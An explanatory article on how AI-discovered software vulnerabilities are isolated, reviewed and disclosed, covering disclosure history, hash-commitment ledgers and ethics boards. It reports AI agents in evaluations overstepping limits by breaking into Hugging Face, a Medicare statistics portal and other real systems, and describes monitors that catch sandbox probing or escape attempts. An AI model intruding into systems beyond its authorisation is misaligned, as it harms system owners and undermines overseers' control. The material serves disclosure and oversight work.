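# Dangerous Exploits Discovered by AI: Isolation, Ethics Review and Disclosure

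## What an AI-discovered exploit is and why its handling matters

An AI-discovered exploit is a method, worked out by an AI system, of breaking into a computer system or defeating some other protection such as encryption. By 2026, language models had found security flaws in operating systems, web browsers and the software that encrypts internet traffic, including some that human reviewers had missed for ten or twenty years. People can repair most of these flaws, but anyone who learns of one before the repair reaches users can use it against them, and the details needed to fix a flaw are largely those needed to attack it. Whoever holds such a finding therefore has to decide whom to tell, in what order and in how much detail. Security researchers have argued about these decisions for decades and have settled on some customs, which AI now strains by finding flaws faster than anyone can repair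 them.

### One invented bug, from discovery to repair

Suppose a few volunteers maintain Pantry, a free program that households use to keep recipes on their own websites. A cook can mark a recipe as private, but because of an old programming mistake, a visitor who sorts the public list by cooking time also sees the private recipes. That mistake is a *vulnerability*. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, defines the term as conditions or behaviour that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy (*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, 2017). Pantry's policy is that private recipes stay private.

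An *exploit* is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability, such as a script that visits every Pantry site, sorts the list and copies whatever appears. A *proof of concept* only shows that the flaw is real, for instance with a test site that holds one private recipe and a note of which click exposes it.

On Monday an AI system reads Pantry's code and notices the mistake. The person or company running that system is the *finder*. The flaw is a *zero-day*, meaning that the people who could fix it do not know of it or that no fix exists yet. (CERT/CC avoids the term because it is hard to define.) On Tuesday the finder writes privately to the volunteers, who are the *maintainers*. If a company sold Pantry, the finder would write to that company, the *vendor*, instead. If nobody answers, or if a dozen other programs have copied the faulty code, the finder can turn to a *coordinator*,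 a neutral body such as CERT/CC or a national computer emergency response team. The coordinator traces the people affected and passes the report on.

The maintainers reproduce the flaw and agree with the finder to keep it secret until a set date. During this period, called the *embargo*, the maintainers write a *patch*, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and the finder may test it. Ideally, according to CERT/CC, the two sides also share drafts of their public notices, obtain a number for the flaw in CVE (the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), and publish on the same day.

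The patch fixes Pantry's code, but each household's site stays vulnerable until the household updates its copy. CERT/CC distinguishes a product, here Pantry, from its instances, here the households' sites. The time between the patch's release and a site's update is called the *patch gap*. It is dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the new, see that the volunteers changed a line about sorting, and so learn where to look for the flaw.

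| Stage | Finder | Maintainer | Coordinator, if involved | Users | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Knows the flaw | Knows nothing | Knows nothing | Know nothing | May have found the flaw separately |
| Report and embargo | Knows the flaw and the planned date | Knows what the report contains | Knows the report and who else has it | Know nothing | May learn of it from a leak |
| Patch released | Knows the flaw and the fix | Knows the flaw and the fix | Knows the flaw and the fix | Can learn that an update exists and why it matters | Can work back from the patch to the flaw |
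| Patch installed | Seldom knows who has updated | Seldom knows who has updated | Seldom knows who has updated | Know that their own copy is safe | Can attack only the copies without the patch |

Defenders have to guess how much attackers know about a flaw, and much of the argument over disclosure is about that guess. CERT/CC warns in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* that a leak becomes more likely as an embargo lengthens and more parties join it, and that if one person can find a flaw, someone else can too.

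### Full disclosure, secrecy and the word "responsible"

Johnson (2017), in *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity*, traces the argument over disclosing security weaknesses to about 1853, when it concerned locks and safes. In software, supporters of *full disclosure* wanted to give every detail to everyone at the same time. Their opponents wanted to keep the details, especially working exploits, from the public.

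In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), who ran Microsoft's security response centre, argued for restraint in publishing exploits. He pointed to five computer worms from the preceding year, including Code Red and Nimda. All five used vulnerabilities for which someone had already published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code down to the file names. In his view, administrators need the patch but have no use for instructions on exploiting the flaw. Once a patch existed, he still wanted researchers to tell the public which products the flaw affected, what damage it could do and how to guard against it.

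His evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Vendors had released patches for those flaws well before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them. So the worms show the harm of publishing exploit code before most people have installed the patch. They provide little evidence about publicizing a flaw that a vendor has left unrepaired, which was the tactic the other side cared about most.

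Within weeks, the security writer Bruce Schneier responded in *Crypto-Gram*. Schneier (2001) treated Culp's essay as one more round of the classic "bug secrecy vs. full disclosure" debate. Some years later, he argued more fully in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* that insecure software hurts its users far more than its maker, so a vendor treats a flaw as a public relations problem and spends money on it only when the publicity is bad enough. By his account, vendors at first ignored private reports. When researchers announced flaws without details, vendors called the flaws theoretical, and they began releasing patches once researchers published everything. Schneier accepted the later custom of giving the vendor a head start, but he thought it worked only as long as the threat of publication remained.

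The two men's factual disagreement was about whether attackers would find the flaws without help and whether vendors would fix flaws that nobody had published. Neither essay offers much more than anecdote on either question, and the answers may differ by vendor and by decade.

The head start was called *responsible disclosure*, which most vendors took to mean that the finder tells only the vendor until a patch is out. People soon disagreed about what counted as responsible. In 2010 a Google researcher published details of a Windows flaw after failing to agree on a timetable with Microsoft, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft announces "coordinated" plan for bug reporting*. According to CERT/CC, vendors call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders call it irresponsible to patch slowly, because each side judges by its own values.

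In the summer of 2010, Microsoft stopped using the term "responsible disclosure". Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) proposed the name that most of the field now uses, and noted that a committee of the standards body ISO had removed "Responsible" from the title of its own draft that April. The new name came with one substantive change, which lets the finder and vendor warn the public early if attacks begin before the patch is ready. Microsoft chose attacks as the trigger because many independent observers can confirm them, whereas nobody can confirm that a vendor is trying hard enough. The AI company Anthropic still uses the old name in its "Responsible Disclosure Policy", which covers flaws that outsiders report to it, but handles the flaws it finds in other people's software under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

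The parties to a disclosure have their own interests, even when the process has a neutral name. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the pressure that Google's bug-hunting team puts on vendors, but pointed out that Google gains when its competitors' products look unsafe. AI companies also benefit, because every striking discovery advertises the model behind it.

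### What AI changed

These customs developed when finding a serious flaw took scarce skill and a lot of time. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview marks the end of that period. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026) that it could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. A thousand runs against the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and yielded several dozen findings. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced working exploits 181 times, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

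Patching has not kept pace with discovery. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629 of them.

In an earlier project with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, an AI model found possible flaws faster than people could check and report them. Anthropic set the predecessor model, Claude Opus 4.6, to work on the browser's code, and it reported its first memory flaw after twenty minutes. One researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate virtual machine, two more confirmed it, and the team filed a report with a patch that the model had written and people had checked. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked Anthropic to send the rest in bulk. Anthropic eventually sent 112 reports, which yielded 22 vulnerabilities, and Mozilla fixed most of the issues in its next release. This is about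 as well as such a project can go, because Mozilla is a large and well-staffed maintainer.

AI can also help by writing patches, but writing the patch is only part of the delay. Microsoft explained in 2010 that checking whether a patch closes a simple flaw is quick, but checking that it breaks nothing else takes much longer, since a failure rate of even 1% could affect millions of customers. Users then still have to install the patch. Anthropic itself said the bottleneck was the human capacity to triage reports and to design and deploy patches.

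AI makes flaws easier to find, which also reopens Schneier's first question, whether attackers would find them anyway. Some open-source maintainers now assume that they would. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* rules require anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public, because several researchers keep reporting the same ones to the security team at once, often on the same day. The finder must still hold back the *reproducer*, the input or script that triggers the fault, and give it to maintainers only on request. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had argued for the rule, saying that a bug that ordinary AI tools can find is by definition not secret. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists maintainers of the internet's name servers among those who seem to agree.

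One developer, Peisach (2026), objected in *Documentation* that a bug anybody could find is still hard to locate, and that announcing it draws many people's attention to something few had noticed. The objection has some force, because duplicate reports prove only that several honest people found the same bug, not that a criminal did. But criminals can run the same tools and don't report what they find, so the duplicates probably understate how many people know about the bug.

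A year earlier, OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025). It expected its models to find more bugs and more complicated ones, which would take longer to fix, so it set no default deadline for vendors. The kernel developers were instead thinking about how long a bug stays secret. If a bug stops being secret before it is fixed, continuing the embargo until the fix is ready protects nobody and only keeps users from learning that they are exposed.

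### Three kinds of finding

How much that matters depends on what is broken, whether a fix exists, who can install it, and whether the fix reveals the flaw.

The Pantry mistake is an ordinary *patchable bug*, and somebody can nearly always write a fix for one. Installing the fix is easier in some cases than others. A company that runs its own web service can fix it for every customer at once, while CERT/CC notes that some household and industrial devices need new firmware or even physical replacement. A patch can also show attackers where the flaw is, and Carlini and colleagues call it "a roadmap to the bug". Mistakes in cryptographic software are patchable bugs too. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognise a bank's website. The fault was in one library's code, which its developers have since patched, and the underlying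 mathematics was sound.

A *consensus flaw* is harder to handle. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers under no single owner, which stay in agreement by applying the same rules. A flaw in those rules, or in the software that applies them, could lead the computers to accept a false entry or disagree about who owns what. Developers can usually write a fix, but the people who operate the computers have to act together to install it, and they may not know one another. If only some of them change the rules, the record can split in two. The developers have to persuade the operators to hurry without telling them why. Because the code is normally public, the fix also reveals where the flaw is while part of the network still runs the old version. CERT/CC asks whom a finder should coordinate with when no single vendor exists, but does not answer the question.

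A *cryptographic weakness* here means a flaw in the mathematics of an encryption or signing method that makes it easier to break than its designers believed. Correcting the code does not help, because the code already does what the design requires. The remedy is normally to move every standard, product and device that relies on the method to a different one, if a trustworthy one exists. Switching does not protect encrypted messages that someone has already saved.

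It is also unclear whom to tell. CERT/CC had the same problem outside cryptography when it warned that attackers can fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. The algorithm's inventors could write another paper but could not repair anyone's product, and nobody had a list of the developers who used it. A replacement for a broken cipher need not reveal the attack, since it is a new design and not a corrected copy of the old one. But if people are urgently told to abandon a method that everyone trusted, every capable mathematician and everyone with a capable AI system will know where to look for the flaw.

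## Isolating a dangerous finding in the first hours

In the first hours after an AI system reports a serious flaw, its operators often can't tell whether the flaw is real, whom it affects or whether anyone can fix it. While they find out, they can still isolate the finding, which means confining it, and anything that would let someone recreate it, to a few people and machines.

The published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI cover some of the steps below. The others are inferred from two general standards, and applying these to an AI's findings takes some judgement. The first is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which advises organisations to contain the damage from a computer security incident and preserve the evidence. The second is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far a recipient may share information, from TLP:RED (only the individuals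 who received it) to TLP:CLEAR (anyone).

### From stopping the run to releasing a report

The first step is to stop the run, so that the system does not build a stronger exploit or try it on a machine within reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic version. A classifier, a separate program that watches what the model does, looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitoring allows more time, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It alerts the safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and triggers an automatic pause if they cannot resolve the alert in that window.

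Both alarms respond to a model that misbehaves. A model that finds a grave flaw during an authorised search is doing what its operators asked, so it may not set off either alarm. Stopping a run because of what it has found is therefore an inference. Taken literally, it would end a bug hunt, which can consist of a thousand runs, because every serious flaw would halt all of them. Halting the one run, and any others working on the same code, would probably be enough. Under NIST's guidance on evidence, it is also better to save the contents of a machine's memory before switching it off.

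Next, the operators cut the agent's outside connections. Anthropic tries to do this in advance by blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access unless the test needs it. They should check the isolation before every evaluation. The sandbox should permit only a connection to the model itself. Everything the model reads and writes passes over that connection, so a tester's finding may also be in the logs of the company that runs the model. Both organisations then need to secure their copies.

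The operators then move the proof of concept and the transcript to encrypted storage, away from the shared folders where engineers normally work. This step is almost entirely inferred, mainly from NIST's advice to keep evidence intact and account for it. The companies have published a few related practices. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), staff avoid filing reports in public bug trackers, where even a title can reveal the flaw. Anthropic records a digital fingerprint of each proof of concept, which would expose later tampering but doesn't keep the contents secret.

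Only named people should then have access. OpenAI handles disclosure correspondence through a dedicated, restricted mailing list. That is looser than naming people for each finding, since everyone on the list presumably sees every report. TLP:RED comes closer to naming people for each finding. A member of OpenAI's disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product, and brings in other teams if it does. This is reasonable self-protection, but it gives more people access early and may let OpenAI protect its own systems before the vendor can protect anyone else's.

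Someone should also log who opens which file and when. If the flaw later becomes public, the log helps investigators tell a leak from an independent rediscovery. OpenAI has a programme manager who keeps records of its disclosures, but the advice to log file access is an inference from NIST's rules on evidence.

The last step, releasing nothing without a person's approval, has the firmest published basis. At OpenAI, a security engineer reviews every report of a flaw found by an automated system before it goes out. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report. Anthropic similarly promises that a human researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports. However, of the 5,087 findings it had reported by November 2026, 3,225 went to maintainers without the check by an outside security firm that the rest received. Some maintainers had asked for the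 raw findings. Approving a report for release is a separate decision from confirming that the flaw is real, and isolation depends on the approval. Isolation also needs a technical barrier, because an agent with a working email account can send a report without approval.

With these steps done, the finding can wait while a review body judges what to do with it.

### The transcript, the prompt and the model

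Isolating the exploit is not enough if someone can easily recreate it. A transcript records what the model read, which ideas it dropped and which commands worked, so someone could use it to write the exploit again even if the operators delete the finished version from the end.

A prompt can reveal nearly as much. Someone who knew which file to examine and what kind of mistake to look for could skip most of the thousand runs that the OpenBSD search took. In the Pantry example, the prompt "Check whether sorting the public list respects privacy" reveals the flaw. "Look for security flaws in Pantry" reveals much less, although a rival who also knew which model had succeeded would have good reason to repeat the search.

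The model is harder to deal with. A language model normally keeps no memory of a finished run, but it keeps the ability that produced the finding, and may well find the flaw again if given the same code and a similar prompt. If its developers later train it on the transcript, it may also learn the method, which is a reason to keep such transcripts out of training data.

The one published example of a company isolating a model followed an incident in July 2026, when models in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) afterwards deactivated and encrypted an unreleased research prototype that had taken part, and withdrew researchers' access to it. OpenAI was responding to what the models had done, but the same measures would keep staff from repeating a discovery. As a more general precaution, Anthropic has reduced the number of people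 and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Nobody can isolate a model that is already on general sale. Anthropic releases its models with classifiers that block exploit writing, but some testers and partners use versions with reduced safeguards. If only one of those versions can find a flaw, restricting access to it leaves some time to respond. If the public version can find the flaw too, keeping the prompt secret only delays its rediscovery, and the Linux kernel developers already assume that this delay is short.

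### Proving a finding without revealing it

While findings stay secret, the finder cannot prove what it knew and when, and nobody else can check a company's claim to have found thousands of flaws. A *hash commitment* helps with both problems.

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can practically recover a text from its fingerprint or find two texts that share one.

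Suppose that on Tuesday the finder of the Pantry flaw writes: "Sorting Pantry's public list by cooking time shows private recipes. k7Q2vR9x." The finder runs this text through a hash function and posts the resulting fingerprint, 4be1…a90c (invented and shortened here). Readers learn only that the finder has committed to something. Six weeks later, when the patch is out, the finder publishes the text, and anyone can run it through the same function. If the fingerprints match, the finder had that exact text on Tuesday. They will not match if the finder changed "cooking time" to "title" to claim a different bug.

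The characters at the end stop someone who suspects a sorting bug from hashing likely sentences until one matches. In practice, they should be random and longer.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws had 7,349 entries, each a hash made with SHA-3-512, a standard function that produces 512-bit fingerprints. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the text behind each hash includes the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic does not list random characters among the contents, but anyone trying to guess the text would need the exact wording of a technical report, which should be enough protection in practice.

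The public sees more of an entry as the finding moves towards publication:

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with a link to a page where readers can normally download the original text and check the hash |
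| If Anthropic withdraws the finding before revealing it | The hash and the commitment date, struck through and marked as withdrawn |

A match proves that the details existed in that form when the hash appeared, but not that the flaw is real or that nobody else found it earlier. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash, so an outsider who wants firm proof of timing needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time. Saved copies would also show whether Anthropic had removed a hash, which it has promised never to do. Subtracting the 5,087 reported findings from the 7,349 entries does not give the number still unreported, because the ledger keeps withdrawn and duplicate entries.

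Making a commitment takes seconds, so a finder can do it before deciding anything else. It also gives the finder less reason to publish early to prove they were first.

### Stores of unfixed flaws as targets

The reports behind the hashes are worth stealing, even though the hashes themselves are useless to a thief. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, and 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this process. Some of the others are duplicates, or bugs that maintainers would not fix. But Anthropic also acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them. If a model finds flaws faster, this backlog will grow unless the reviewers also speed up. The reports are also held in more than one place, because Anthropic divides the review work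 among six firms.

Thieves have taken information of this kind before. On 9 August 2025 the security company F5 discovered intruders in its systems. They had stolen part of the source code of BIG-IP, its main line of products for managing and protecting network traffic, and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. In a filing with the US financial regulator, F5 blamed a state-backed group with long-term access, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). F5 made the theft public on 15 October, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive the same day. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quotes CISA's warning that access to the source code could give the intruders a technical advantage.

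According to F5's statement, quoted in *F5 Breach* (Underhill, 2025), the intruders took the files from the product development environment and from "engineering knowledge management platforms", where engineers record what they know. Details of unfixed flaws collect there because the people repairing the flaws need them, so moving the details somewhere safer slows the repair.

The Shadow Brokers leak shows what can happen after such a theft. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had apparently come from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the group published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world, disrupting British hospitals among many other victims. The leak included finished exploits, so criminals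 had little left to do. A thief who steals only a description of a flaw still has to write the exploit, although AI now makes that much easier.

A finder should keep no more than the repair requires. Once a maintainer has reproduced a flaw, the finder can often delete a working exploit and keep the proof of concept. Reporting flaws faster further reduces how much the finder holds. Neither measure helps much with a weakness that nobody can patch quickly. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses of this kind.

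### When the flaw has already affected someone

While a finding stays in the laboratory, a few days of silence harm nobody unless an attacker already knows of the flaw. But if the AI has already used the flaw to break into someone's real system, the finder must tell the owner at once, even if the details stay secret from everyone else. The owner needs to look for damage, replace passwords and perhaps inform their own users.

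The owner of the system and the vendor of the faulty software may be different parties. The vendor needs enough detail to write a patch, while the owner first needs to know what the intruder reached, when, and how to shut it out. The finder can usually tell the owner this without handing over a working exploit. After the July incident, OpenAI reported a software flaw to the vendor and separately notified the owners of other services on which its models had used accounts without permission.

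Anthropic's handling of its own incidents gives some idea of how quickly a company can act. On Thursday 23 July 2026 it began checking old test records for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday it sent notices to the three affected organisations and reached two, neither of which had noticed the intrusion. On Thursday 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Prompt notice still depends on somebody watching the runs as they happen, since Anthropic sent these notices within days of starting its check but months after the earliest incidents, which dated from April.

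The Australian case went much worse. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. Its email went to an address for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

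Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the total delay at 84 days. For roughly the first eight weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what had happened. The next four weeks are harder to excuse. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company needs to check its facts before telling the public that a government site was breached, but the site's owner could have acted on a provisional warning much sooner and was better placed than OpenAI to examine the site's logs.

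Where the report was sent also mattered. OpenAI's disclosure policy favours a vendor's usual security inbox, which suits a flaw found in a laboratory. A break-in that has already happened should be reported to a person who answers, with a phone call to the national cybersecurity agency if nobody does. The government also contributed to the delay. The minister responsible for the agency admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quoted the prime minister as saying that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

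Six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers public reports on models that act against their instructions. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify a third party. The lack of a timetable may be defensible for the public report, since early publicity could expose the victim to further attacks. But the private notice to the third party needs its own deadline of hours, or at most a few days, because the cases that take longest to investigate can also be those in which an outsider has been harmed.

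### The cost of telling few people

Limiting access to a finding also keeps out people who could help. If only three people may see it, work on it has to wait until they are available, and if none of them knows the affected code, they may miss a mistake in the AI's report. The person best able to judge a flaw is often the maintainer, who works outside the organisation. Anthropic used three people to check its model's first Firefox flaw, but few organisations can spare that many for each of several thousand findings.

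Tight control can also keep findings from people who have to prepare for an attack. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. It later let them share their findings more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* linked the change to private pressure from financial regulators, most of whom were outside the programme and objected to findings staying inside it.

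Outsiders can check a finding without making it public. After its July incidents, Anthropic opened talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, about a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and could query the models involved. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted transcript and withhold the others to protect the affected organisations. An outside specialist could check a dangerous flaw in a similar way, by reproducing it on the finder's own machines and taking no copy away.

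Different parts of a finding can carry different Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels, which is another way to limit the drawbacks of isolation. The transcript and any working exploit can stay at TLP:RED while the report goes to the maintainer under TLP:AMBER, which lets the recipient share it with colleagues who need it. The engineer who writes the patch needs the location of the flaw and a proof of concept, but seldom a finished exploit. An executive deciding whether to warn customers usually needs only the product's name and the harm an attacker could do.

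## Ethics boards and other bodies that could decide

Security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic normally check a report of a flaw before it goes out, but neither company's disclosure policy names an ethics board or other *review body*, meaning a group that must judge a finding before anyone uses or shares it.

Both policies still allow decisions that have little to do with whether the flaw is real. Anthropic may depart from its timetable for a "compelling security-related reason", and may withhold technical details for longer when a flaw affects unusually many users. OpenAI may publish without the vendor's consent if it thinks the vendor is unlikely to act, or if publication is essential to protect the public or OpenAI itself. Neither company says who makes these decisions. An engineer who can reproduce a crash may not know whether hospitals should be told about a flaw before everyone else.

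In a joint statement of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had reported weaknesses in widely used cryptography to US officials and consulted them closely on what to disclose and when. They mentioned no review body, but this is only weak evidence that they lack one, since a company can have rules it doesn't publish. Some laboratories have internal groups that review risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, a Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but its role under the framework doesn't include ruling on individual flaws in other people's software. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, has less to judge because it publishes on a fixed timetable. Ethics review of individual exploits may well happen in private, but none of these companies appears to have publicly promised it.

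### The teams and auditors of the White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have promised new overseers that could, in principle, take on such decisions. Their executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new term for AI, on 29 September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board of directors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December the companies agreed to have the team and the auditor in place by the end of the month. Minimum internal standards and a meeting of the board committee are due by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

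These overseers probably won't deal with exploit findings. The accord, as printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), asks companies to monitor what their models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An auditor working from that text would ask about the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and whether a company knew that its model could write exploits. But if a model found a flaw during an authorised search, the auditor would have no obvious reason to ask whom the company told or how long it waited to tell them.

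The companies could extend the remit when they write their minimum standards, but the accord is voluntary, so nobody can make them. It also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, so six auditors may each check different things. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) described the approach as corporate self-policing.

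### University boards and the Menlo Report

Universities have had ethics boards for decades. In the United States, federal regulations called the Common Rule require such a board to review government-funded research on human subjects. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. A researcher who wanted to interview ten cooks about their recipes would at least have to ask the board. An AI system that reads Pantry's code obtains neither kind of information, so the project would fall outside the board's remit even if the system found a way into thousands of households' websites.

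Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, tried to close this gap for computing research, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They proposed asking whether research could harm people, and not only whether people take part in it. They took three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 document behind the American rules for medical research, and added a fourth:

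- *Respect for persons.* People take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and researchers also respect those whom the work affects without being its subjects.
- *Beneficence.* Researchers assess harms and benefits systematically, for everyone with a stake, and try to reduce the former and increase the latter.
- *Justice.* The burdens and benefits of research fall fairly on different people.
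- *Respect for law and public interest.* Researchers check which laws apply, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

The report's discussion of justice includes the case of publishing a new vulnerability. Developers carry the burden, and attackers may gain more than users in the short term, because they may exploit the information faster than anyone can act on it to reduce the harm. The balance therefore depends on timing. This framing is sound, but it does not help a board quantify the balance. Openness about results can also conflict directly with beneficence when the result is an exploit. The report deliberately recommends no means of enforcement.

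Its practical advice is more useful here. Researchers must point out the risks of their work rather than rely on a board to notice them. They should prepare for unlikely disasters, for instance with a list of people to notify. The paper also warned that boards with little knowledge of computing might mistake a risky study for one that needs no full review. A case in Minnesota later showed how that can happen.

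### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could introduce a vulnerability into the Linux kernel hidden in a small patch that looked helpful. They sent patches to the kernel's developers from two anonymous email addresses and told nobody that it was an experiment. The developers accepted none of the three patches that contained bugs.

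The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading academic security conferences, accepted the resulting paper. Its programme committee later published an unusually frank account of its role in this, IEEE S&P (2021). Four reviewers had rated the paper in the top 5% of submissions. One of them briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody followed it up. After the researchers announced the work in November 2020 and others objected, the conference's chairs asked the researchers to consult their university's ethics board, when the experiment was already about three months old.

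The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research and was therefore outside its jurisdiction. The conference in effect treated that decision as ethical clearance and kept the paper, although the board had not ruled on whether the study was ethical.

In April 2021, the same group sent the kernel developers poor patches from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected a second experiment and called for a ban on the university's contributions. The university's computer science department suspended the research on the day it learned the details, according to its *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (University of Minnesota, 2021). The conference's whole committee examined the paperwork only after this, and found that the researchers had given the board too little detail. It concluded that they had violated the autonomy of people affected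 by the work, and that a test on a simulated project would have taught at least as much with far less risk. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee voted on retracting it. In *An open letter to the Linux community*, Lu (2021) apologised for not finding a way to consult the developers and get permission first.

The study also failed as science, because three patches were hardly enough to settle whether review catches hidden bugs. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board said that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that their review had worked as intended, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* (2021). The conference committee was less sure, because the developers had not necessarily rejected the patches for their hidden bugs.

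Cleaning up took far more work than a proper review would have. Developers rechecked the university's earlier contributions, and a commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 reviewers credited in the advisory board's report. The board wanted the university to review patches internally before sending any more. Until it did, patches from Minnesota would "continue to find a chilly reception" (quoted in Mott, *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*).

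### Review when the work is already done

After the Minnesota affair, IEEE S&P announced a standing ethics committee that could reject a paper regardless of its technical merit. A university board's approval would not exempt a paper from this review. ACM CCS, another of the four leading conferences, now tells authors that such approval is neither strictly necessary nor always enough.

The USENIX Security Symposium has repeatedly changed its ethics rules. In 2025 it made an ethics section compulsory. Over 20% of papers failed in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026). For 2026 it asked for an analysis of everyone with a stake in the work, a method that *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains. The current rules, for the 2027 symposium, strongly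 encourage an ethics appendix but no longer require one. Reviewers still judge the ethics of every submission and can reject a paper on those grounds. USENIX expects established kinds of research to need little analysis, so that authors and reviewers can focus on new or substantial risks.

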